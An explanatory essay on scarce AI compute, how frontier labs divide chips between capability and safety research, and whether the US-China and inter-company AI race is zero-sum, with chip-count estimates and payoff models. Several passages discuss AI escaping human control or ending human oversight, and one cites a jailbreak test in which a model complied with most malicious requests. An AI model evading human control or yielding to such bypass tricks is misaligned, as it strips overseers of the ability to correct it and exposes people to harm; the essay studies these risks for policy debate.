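# Scarce compute and the AI race: urgency to win versus safety as a shared interest

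## Compute, its competing uses and what zero-sum means

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable AI systems, both among companies and between the United States and China. Both contests depend on compute, the computing power of AI chips in data centres, and the leaders of most major AI companies say they cannot buy as many chips as they want. A developer that uses chips to make its models safe cannot use the same chips at the same time to make its next model stronger. Some conclude that the leader must hurry, because a rival gains whatever the leader gives up by being cautious. Others reply that an AI disaster would hurt every competitor, so they all have a stake in preventing one.

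### What compute is and why it runs short

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts, step by step, until the model gives useful answers. This adjustment is called training, and running the finished model is called inference. Both require enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, which AI chips are designed to do in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and Google and Amazon design their own AI chips.

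These chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) uses Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, as that unit. Epoch, a research group that tracks the industry, divides the number of basic operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's number, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A chip-hour is one H100-equivalent working for an hour. The conversion is cruder for inference than for training, because newer hardware can improve inference far more than its raw arithmetic speed suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

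Even companies with plenty of money can't just buy more compute, mostly because a few firms control each stage of chip production, and output grows only as fast as the slowest stage. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designed them. TSMC needs lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. In December 2025 a Micron executive called the memory shortage the "most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in a 25-year career. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, still treat memory as the bottleneck and use projected memory shipments to work out how many AI chips the industry can build through 2027.

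The chips also need data centres with enough power to run them. Each chip draws about 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven running continuously. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene data centre will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and will cost $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Power on that scale takes years to supply. Fortune (2026) cites Berkeley Lab research finding that the median American power project that opened in 2025 took five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating commercially, although companies typically ask for two.

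Suppliers have their own reasons not to expand quickly, which compute researcher Lennart Heim describes in the Scientific American interview *What is the AI compute crunch*. A partly empty chip factory can ruin its owner, so TSMC will not build for demand that may never come. Gas turbine makers, after a decade of flat sales, are just as wary when an AI company asks for several times their usual output.

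The computing capacity that the industry adds each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Sevilla (2026) compared this trend with demand in *Is a compute crunch coming?* and found that demand has grown faster. So "scarce" here means that supply falls short of demand even though it is growing very fast. Customers noticed the shortage in the spring of 2026, when heavy users of Anthropic's model Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. One cause of such limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), is that developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand they will have. They risk reducing their margins if they buy too much and losing customers if they buy too little.

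### Three uses of one pool

A frontier developer, one whose models are among the most capable anywhere, puts its compute to three main uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of the choice among them, defines them roughly as follows.

- **Capability research** trains stronger models and tests better ways of training them.
- **Safety research** makes models less likely to cause harm or escape human control.
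- **Serving customers** means running finished models for the people who use them, which includes answering questions and writing code.

Most of the compute for capability research goes to work other than the final training run. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. A company at the frontier has many plausible ideas and must spend heavily on experiments to learn which work at scale. For that reason, Heim prefers to contrast research with serving customers, rather than training with inference.

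The three uses largely draw on the same chips. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which the company divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also warns investors that leased hardware may turn out to suit its needs poorly, so the pool is not perfectly interchangeable, but it is close enough that giving one team more chips usually means giving another team fewer.

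Companies' actual compute use falls into more than three categories. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute, and its template has separate entries for idle chips and for classifiers that watch for misuse. It also splits the models' work for the company's own staff between capability and other purposes. Even the simplest figure, the safety share, depends on how it is defined. In Gan's starting case, which he assumed for the sake of calculation, capability research gets 50 percent of compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. Safety then has 5 percent of all compute but 9 percent of research compute, so a safety share quoted without its denominator can be off by a factor of nearly two. Anthropic now treats the division of compute as something outsiders should be able to follow, and reports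 it as one of three quantities in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

### Three questions that the debate runs together

People who argue from scarcity often combine three claims: chips are scarce, so safety work slows development, so the rival wins. Someone can accept any one of these claims while rejecting the others.

In Gan's model, every unit of compute goes to exactly one use, so the three shares must add up to one. But the same work can serve more than one purpose. Dean and Larsen separate out the part of customer service that feeds back into training, where a single chip-hour both serves a customer and helps to build the next model. Safety research can also have more than one benefit. If it makes a model follow instructions more reliably, the model becomes easier to control and easier to sell. Gan runs cases in which safety research advances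 capability as a by-product. Dean and Larsen count any work with such an effect as capability research, whatever else it achieves, because they want a measure that a company cannot game by relabelling its projects.

The trade-off is therefore greatest for safety work with no commercial by-product. When safety work also has commercial value, it costs the company less on balance, but it also does less to slow the race.

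Scarcity makes each chip-hour expensive, but the total burden of safety work also depends on how many chip-hours it needs, so it can be trivial or very large. Suppose a company with Gan's starting shares doubles its safety share from 5 to 10 percent of all compute and takes the whole increase from capability research. Capability research drops from 50 percent to 45, a cut of one tenth. If the company's total compute doubles every nine months, its capability researchers are back to their old number of chips in about six weeks. If the safety share rises to 30 percent instead, capability research loses half its chips and takes nine months to get them back. These figures count only chips, and research usually slows less than proportionally when it loses them.

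The company can also take the chips for safety work from those that serve its customers. Capability research then continues at its old pace, but customers get less service and the company loses revenue.

When a company moves chips from capability research to safety research, its rivals gain no chips, but their competitive position may improve. If the company is ahead, its lead (the time a rival would need to match its best model) may shrink, and it may lose customers. A company that buys less compute out of caution, however, may well leave more for its competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, so if one cancels a contract, the other can take up the capacity.

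When one side's lead shrinks, the other side may or may not gain, depending on what they are competing for and what both could lose.

### Zero-sum and mixed-motive contests

A contest is zero-sum if one side gains whatever the other loses, so the total is fixed. Poker among friends is zero-sum because the players leave with the same total amount of money they brought. In a mixed-motive contest, the sides compete for a prize but share some of the losses or gains. Their choices affect the total as well as how it is divided, so they have reasons both to fight and to cooperate.

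Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. The winner takes all of it, but if there is a disaster, nobody gets anything. If the probability of disaster is *p*, the expected total is 100 × (1 − *p*). The probabilities below are invented for the example.

| Situation | Chance of disaster | Expected total | Each side's expectation if evenly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster is impossible | 0% | 100 | 50 |
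| Both sides are careful | 5% | 95 | 47.5 |
| Both sides race | 30% | 70 | 35 |

For any given risk of disaster, dividing the prize is zero-sum, because each percentage point that one side adds to its chance of winning comes off the other's. But the two sides' combined chance of winning falls by 25 points when both race instead of taking care, so the contest as a whole is not zero-sum.

The example's assumptions are unfavorable to cooperation, because losing the race is worth nothing, the same as a disaster. Even so, two evenly matched sides both do better if both are careful. If second place were worth something, as it normally is in business, the two sides together would lose even more in a disaster.

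The shared interest does require that caution change the odds of disaster. If the chance of disaster were 30 percent whatever anyone did, the total would stay at 70, and the contest would be zero-sum again. A person who thinks disaster is impossible and a person who thinks no one can affect its likelihood would therefore both conclude that all they can do is try to win.

The disaster must also be one that all sides would suffer. Gan models a permanent loss of human control over AI, which would harm everyone. A smaller failure, such as a model leaking its users' data, may hurt only the company responsible and send its customers to a competitor, which can then benefit from that company's carelessness.

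A shared interest does not guarantee careful behaviour. In the example, a side would still gain from racing, even at the 30 percent risk, if racing raised its chance of winning from 50 percent to more than about 68 percent.

### Two contests, possibly two answers

The companies with the most compute in 2025 and 2026 were, in Epoch AI's judgement, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, all of them American. The document Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, shows the pressure among them. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company's position is that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research, and that it will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too.

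An early article in Foreign Affairs described the United States and China as increasingly viewing AI as a zero-sum game, and called compute the neglected third ingredient beside data and algorithms. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, summarizes the argument leading companies and investors were later making that whoever leads in AI will control information, economic development and science, perhaps irreversibly. Werner thinks this framing is partly self-fulfilling. If Chinese leaders believe it, they have every reason to do whatever it takes to catch up, and their effort then confirms American fears.

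The contest among American companies differs from the one between the United States and China in ways that could change the answer. A single American law can bind every American company at once, but no authority can bind both governments. American companies use the same chip factories and cloud providers, so capacity that one gives up can go to another. Export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad, keep much of that capacity from reaching China. A company that comes second can keep selling its models, while a government may fear that coming second would leave it permanently weaker militarily. A person can consistently think that American companies should slow down together and that the United States should stay ahead of China.

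Advocates of urgency argue that the first to build very powerful AI may gain an advantage that latecomers cannot undo, and that a less careful rival is close enough to get there first. They conclude that scarce compute should go to extending the lead, because only the leader will be able to decide how safely the technology develops.

People who see safety as a shared interest believe that losing control of AI would ruin the winner of the race as well as the losers, so compute used to make this less likely benefits every competitor, including those who contributed none of it. They want the leading competitors to slow down, preferably together, because a lead is worth little if racing causes that loss of control.

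## The strategic argument for urgency and the replies to it

The case for urgency concerns AI more powerful than any that exists today, so the evidence for it is mostly argument. Its advocates usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent people at every intellectual task, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Their reasoning has five steps:

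1. Sufficiently advanced AI gives whoever controls it decisive power over everyone else.
2. The country that leads in AI sets the rules for how the world uses it.
3. Compute decides who leads.
4. The United States' advantage in compute is temporary.
5. So the United States must use that advantage now.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 are empirical, though they partly depend on future events. Step 2 combines a prediction with a judgement that American rules would be better than Chinese ones. Step 5 depends on values even if the first four steps are true, because a government has to weigh a rival's victory against a disaster that would hit everyone. Mateusz, who analysed a similar argument at the think tank Convergence Analysis, notes that people usually debate only the conclusion and assume the earlier steps.

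### Aschenbrenner's version and Anthropic's

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the military case for urgency in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his series Situational Awareness. He expects superintelligent systems to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, so a country could make a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade. He draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles.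 He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if AI also takes over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one (an "intelligence explosion").

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, puts less weight on war and describes two futures. In the first, the United States tightens export controls, stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), and promotes American AI at home and abroad. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so a breakthrough that year reaches China only in 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set the rules. In the second future, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster than the United States does, its military hackers become more dangerous, and cheap Chinese models running in Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through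 poorer countries.

Anthropic also cites a current example, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks on its own. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026, and with its help the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure. This is the best evidence in either text, because the model exists. It shows that a lead of some months can give a temporary advantage, which is much less than decisive power.

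Anthropic sells AI, and the policies it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter reply, likens the company's policy writing to religious dogma and says the company is unwilling to consider contrary evidence. That criticism is too harsh, since Anthropic does answer the common objections that controls push China to build its own chips and that scarcity makes Chinese developers more inventive. But it doesn't address whether seeking a commanding lead might make China race harder.

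### Decisive power

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question how large a lead would be needed to dominate a rival. They suggest that it may require being at level 30 while the rival is at level 15, whereas advocates of racing seem to imagine some level of AI that dominates everyone who is one level behind. A gap of that size would be hard to open, because a rival who saw it coming could steal the leading model, sabotage the data centre or fire missiles at it. Aschenbrenner agrees about the risk of theft. In 2024 he thought Chinese spies could take American companies' secrets almost at will, and concluded that the companies must lock them down at once.

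Even a very large advantage may not let a country impose its will. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the stronger side failed to get the political outcome it wanted. Both sides of the argument can therefore cite Iraq, since American forces destroyed its army in days in 1991, but a later war there did not produce the order the United States sought. Setting the rules for the future requires achieving a political outcome, as the United States failed to do in that later war.

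Nuclear weapons make it harder still. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even against superintelligence. An advocate of urgency can reply that people cannot know the limits of something far smarter than them. Rendall and colleagues accept this, comparing such speculation to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. But if superintelligence is that far beyond human understanding, its owners may not be able to control it. An intelligence explosion is the quickest way to a decisive lead, but it also leaves the least time to ensure that any human remains in charge.

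Anthropic argues for urgency almost without relying on decisive power. The company dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and describes an ongoing contest for advantage instead. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) also say there is no finish line, but they use this to argue against urgency. The race to the Moon ended when someone planted a flag there. In AI, they say, the only lasting victory would be to conquer the rival, cripple its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission, and politicians who talk of winning rarely say they want any of these. Without a finish line, a country that falls behind this year can catch up later. Caution then does about as much harm as a temporary setback in any other important industry, unless early advantages compound.

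### Who sets the rules

Anthropic wants democracies to lead because rulers have so far needed people to carry out repression, and powerful AI may remove that need. It gives China's surveillance of minorities in Xinjiang as an early example. It also cites evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test using a common trick for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

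It is less clear that having the most capable model determines whose rules prevail. Arbel and Tokson see few network effects in AI, meaning that a model does not become much more useful to one customer because others use it too. Customers can therefore switch when something cheaper or more convenient appears. Anthropic's second scenario supports this, since the Chinese models in it are slightly worse than the American ones but spread because they are cheap and customers can run them on their own premises. If influence comes from wide use, the chips that serve customers may contribute as much to it as the chips that train the next model.

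The judgement behind step 2 is also open to dispute. Aschenbrenner says he prefers democracies because he does not know what the right values are, and wants a world that can correct its mistakes through competition and experiment. An American monopoly on superintelligence would remove some of that competition, and Rendall and colleagues warn that it could also empower a dictator inside the United States. Still, it would be a mistake to dismiss the worry about China. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, supports building the means to slow down. Yet in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he thinks that people concerned with AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that slowing down could hand power to authoritarian governments, perhaps for good.

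### Compute and leaking knowledge

Anthropic argues for step 3 by saying that better algorithms are no substitute for chips, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. As AI models do more of this research, a developer with more chips can run more AI researchers. Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security, made the same point to the Senate in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), calling access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up.

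Arbel and Tokson reply that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its followers too, because knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and revealed little about how it worked. But competitors now knew that the approach was worth pursuing, and four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used it too. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, spreads knowledge even faster. Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies, which used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic treats these campaigns as a leak it should stop, while Arbel and Tokson think such leaks are normal in AI.

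They are much closer on hardware. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, such as the lead in the most advanced lithography machines, which depend on huge investments and on manufacturing skills that nobody can copy from a paper. They would accept a policy of building up chip design, data centres and power supply. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thought in 2024 that China's older chip technology was good enough, and that China could outbuild the United States in electricity and then steal the algorithms. His forecast about chips has not held up well so far. Anthropic reports that leading Chinese developers name scarce compute as a chief constraint on their progress.

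Capability research mostly produces knowledge, and a lead in knowledge is hard to keep because knowledge leaks to other countries. Moving chips from safety research to capability research is therefore a poor way to get a durable lead, even if compute is as important as Anthropic says.

### What is temporary

Step 4 is about a political opportunity that Anthropic expects to close, even though it writes that the gap in compute appears to be widening. Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them in data centres abroad, and Congress or the president may loosen the rules further. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to restrict the renting, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic published its paper. The urgency therefore applies to legislators and customs officers, and a laboratory does nothing to close this opportunity by giving more of its chips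 to safety research.

The second reason to think that time is short does apply to laboratories. If AI can improve AI, a small lead today might grow into a very large one. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because technologies usually show diminishing returns and the effort would eventually run into limits on hardware and electricity. China is strong in electricity. Chhabra told the Senate that it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American figure. Followers would also benefit from self-improving AI once they had it, and would catch up unless the leader's growth was exponential. Arbel and Tokson admit that the answer depends on whether it would be. This is the best empirical argument for urgency, and nobody can settle it by reasoning about past technologies.

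### Spending a lead on safety

Many people who favour urgency do so partly for safety. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a large lead so that it can "cash in" some of it when the danger is greatest, for instance by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion or by moving much of its compute to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. On his figures, a developer two years ahead could stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead, while one two months ahead would end up four months behind. Anthropic adds that a close race puts pressure on companies to release models without enough testing and makes governments hesitant to regulate.

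Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". Its great advantage is that a careful developer can do it alone, without a treaty. But the developer gets only as much time as its lead provides, which might not be much if everyone is racing. When that time runs out, a less careful rival still reaches the same dangerous point. Aschenbrenner's answer is that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on dangerous technology and common safety norms. Rendall and colleagues find this implausible because it assumes that China would neither attack first nor refuse, and that the American government would care enough about safety to make the offer. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration, which has announced that it wants "global AI dominance".

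Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a different argument against the idea, using a model from Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). In this model, the *safety range* is the most capable AI that a developer could build or deploy safely, and the *capability frontier* is the most capable AI that it has built or deployed. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. Safety research extends the range, and testing shows how close the frontier is to the limit of that range. The developer also needs *capability restraint*, the ability to hold the frontier back when it would otherwise exceed the range.

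Racing makes developers less willing to hold back, and without that restraint, safety tests and methods for supervising AI systems lose much of their value. A test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use to a developer that feels it cannot stop. Most supervision methods work only up to a certain level of capability, so they also depend on developers being willing to stop before they pass it.

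Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. They learn less from each generation, so they reach the next with a smaller safety range than they would have at a slower pace.

Advocates of urgency have a good reply to this last point. A month of safety research may accomplish more later, when researchers can study stronger models and use them to help with the work. In that case it makes sense to hurry now and slow down later. But the plan works only if the leader does slow down, despite the same fear of its rival that made it hurry. Its lead must also be long enough for it to slow down without being overtaken, which is an empirical question.

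It also matters how the leader got its lead. It can speed up its own research, which leaves less time for safety work and spreads knowledge to its rivals, or it can slow its rivals with export controls and better security, which takes few chips from safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call both racing, but the argument about spending a lead supports the second method much better than the first. Anthropic's recommendations are mostly of the second kind.

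### Racing and the rival's response

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that export controls feed the self-fulfilling race that Werner warned of. By early 2025, China had responded to the controls by banning exports of critical minerals. Triolo also thinks that if Chinese leaders came to believe American companies were close to AGI, using chips made in Taiwan, they might act against the island when they otherwise would not. He says that no safety rules can apply worldwide without China.

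Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the choice as a table of payoffs, which they revise as their argument proceeds. They ask readers to focus on the ranking of the payoffs rather than their size.

| What the two sides do | As advocates of racing see it | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting decisive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | Racer 4, other 0 | Racer 4, other 0 | Racer 3, other 0 |
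| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

In the first two versions, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In the last version, racing gains nothing if the rival holds back but is still the better choice if the rival races, so a government that took its rival's choice as given would have no reason to hold back.

The case against racing therefore depends on restraint changing what the rival does. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if it cuts the rival's chance of racing by more than a third, for example from 90 percent to below 60. That is a lot to expect from one side's good example, which is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also want agreements with inspections and penalties.

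The evidence on whether China is already racing is mixed. Chhabra quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "firmly seize the initiative in AI". Rendall and colleagues find little in China's public words or conduct to suggest a sprint to superintelligence, and cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed almost all of that story. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended an AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project but, according to Mateusz, cited no evidence that the Chinese government meant to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage. China may well want to lead in AI, as Xi's words indicate, without seeking domination through superintelligence. If so, American conduct could still influence what China does next.

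Aschenbrenner thinks it safer to assume an all-out Chinese effort, and he calls the hope for a treaty fanciful. In the 1980s the superpowers could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a little cheating would not have mattered. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a little cheating is enough to win. This is a serious objection to any agreement, but it depends on step 1, which also makes it more dangerous to have no agreement, because the side that is behind has a reason to attack before it is too late. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous".

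### A case for speed from outside the industry

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, defends speed on different grounds. Her essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), produced with the RAND Corporation, argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. In her account, the period before AGI is dangerous because each government has to guess how far its rival has got and what the result could do. Moving through that period faster would leave less time for a wrong guess to start a war. This argument does not require the United States to win, or its rules to be better than China's.

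The volume's contributors, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, disagree about whether this ambiguous period or the race itself is the greater danger. Kreps's view is most persuasive if everyone will be able to recognize AGI when it arrives. If AI development has no clear endpoint, each new generation of models will renew the uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. A faster race would give them less time to find out which was right.

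RAND has also published a strategy that takes neither side. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare for AGI, whatever the pace of development, by making its AI ecosystem more resilient and finding ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. If this worked, losing part of a lead would be less frightening, and developers would face less pressure to hurry.

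### How bad a rival's victory would be

People who agree on all these facts could still disagree about step 5. Carlsmith gives an example with invented probabilities. If one country rushes to superintelligence alone, there is a 50 percent chance of human extinction, and if humanity survives, that country shapes the world. If its rival gets there first, the chance of extinction is 60 percent. If neither rushes, the chance is 10 percent, and the resulting world is somewhere between what the two countries would have chosen.

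Suppose the first country values extinction at 0, its own victory at 1, and its rival's victory at *v*. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5. If both countries hold back, and the resulting world is exactly halfway between the two victories, the outcome is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2. Rushing is better only if *v* is below about 0.11, meaning the country considers its rival's victory nearly as bad as extinction.

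The answer changes if the rival is certain to rush. Holding back is then worth 0.4 × *v*, which is less than 0.5 even for someone who does not mind who wins. Getting there first is better because the country believes it is the slightly safer builder.

The answer also changes if caution reduces the risk by less. Suppose holding back together lowers the risk of extinction only to 40 percent. A country would then prefer to rush if it valued its rival's victory at less than two thirds of its own, as many governments would.

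Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that extinction would be substantially worse than domination by a rival, but leave this out of their tables. Others may feel the opposite. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red": officials who think that way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Someone who believes that a rival's victory would mean permanent totalitarian rule might put *v* at zero or below. Counting chips could help establish whether the rival is close enough to win, but it could not prove that person's valuation wrong.

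## Counts of chips and the gap between the United States and China

Nobody publishes a full count of the world's AI chips. Analysts estimate it from chipmakers' sales, AI companies' disclosures about their power and spending, and satellite photographs of data centres. Published figures for the American advantage over China range from about 5 to 1 to 25 to 1, and the highest and lowest can both be roughly right because these methods measure different things.

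### Who uses the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. Cloud companies need time to install what they buy, so fewer were running, about 16 million if installation takes three months or about 12 million if it takes six.

Finding out who uses the chips is harder. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converts the last figure into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using an assumed mix of chips and the power each kind draws. As a check, it divides the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by plausible rental prices and gets a broadly similar answer.

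The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's computing capacity at about 70 percent of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly just over 40 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch suspects Anthropic's spending rose late in the year. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but outsiders don't know how much goes to their frontier labs and how much to advertising systems or, in Google's case, cloud customers.

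Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, with 90 percent confidence intervals:

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
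| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The medians for the five leading laboratories add up to about 6.1 million chips, which is 38 percent of the world's running chips if installation takes three months and 51 percent if it takes six. Epoch's conclusion that they use less than half of the world's AI compute is therefore probably right, but not by a safe margin. The rest of that compute runs smaller developers' models, models that anyone can download, and systems that recommend videos or generate images.

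The contest over chips need not yet be zero-sum between OpenAI and Anthropic. Together they had perhaps 15 to 20 percent of running compute, so each can still grow by outbidding advertisers and smaller developers instead of the other. That may not last. In an illustration from Epoch, the two start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80 percent within five years, and from then on one could grow faster than the world's supply only by taking share from the other.

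### Fixed this quarter, fast-growing over years

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

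Even so, Axios concluded in April 2026 that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet full demand, although the largest cloud companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion that year. Rising rental prices are also good evidence of a shortage. Epoch AI reports that they rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, even though chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, which makes compute cheaper to supply.

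More spending can't end the shortage quickly because companies buy compute years ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of compute, which the two companies will deliver over several years. The buildings must go up first, and that alone can take two years. The compute a laboratory can use this quarter therefore depends mostly on what it ordered long before.

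The quick way for a laboratory to get more compute is to take over chips that are already running. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2 from its competitor SpaceXAI. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. Such a deal only transfers the use of chips from one laboratory to another.

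Over a year or more, growth in total capacity is much larger than such transfers. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. The nine-month doubling time given earlier is longer because it covers only the capacity added each quarter since 2024, which excludes the sudden jump in Nvidia's AI sales in 2023.

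The growth rate also depends on what the chips are used for. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times.

This growth can't continue indefinitely. The industry's investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. Epoch calculates that investment would have to more than double every year if the leading laboratories used up their room to grow and still wanted four times as much compute each year. It thinks that would be feasible only if AI were already accelerating economic growth dramatically.

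### How much compute China has

In November 2026 Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had earlier estimated that China had about 15 percent of the world's compute and that all countries other than these two had 10 percent, which leaves the United States with five times as much as China. Anthropic cites a study that projects a ratio of about 11 to 1 if the United States tightens its restrictions. The United States has only just tightened them, so about 9 to 1 is a reasonable working figure, though it could easily be off by two or three in either direction.

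Spending figures give a rough check. According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese companies reportedly spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and export controls made each unit of compute about 60 percent more expensive for them. Together, these figures imply that American companies bought about 6.4 times as much new compute as Chinese companies that year.

On these numbers, small budgets explain more of the gap than high prices do. Brookings also lists limited capital, along with export controls, as a constraint on Chinese developers. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. TIME quotes him as saying, "Money has never been the problem for us." Both explanations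 can be true, because a company that can't buy the chips it wants will also report low spending on them.

China's own production is much further behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are far less powerful, so its output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Using the high end of Epoch's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia raises that share to only 6 percent.

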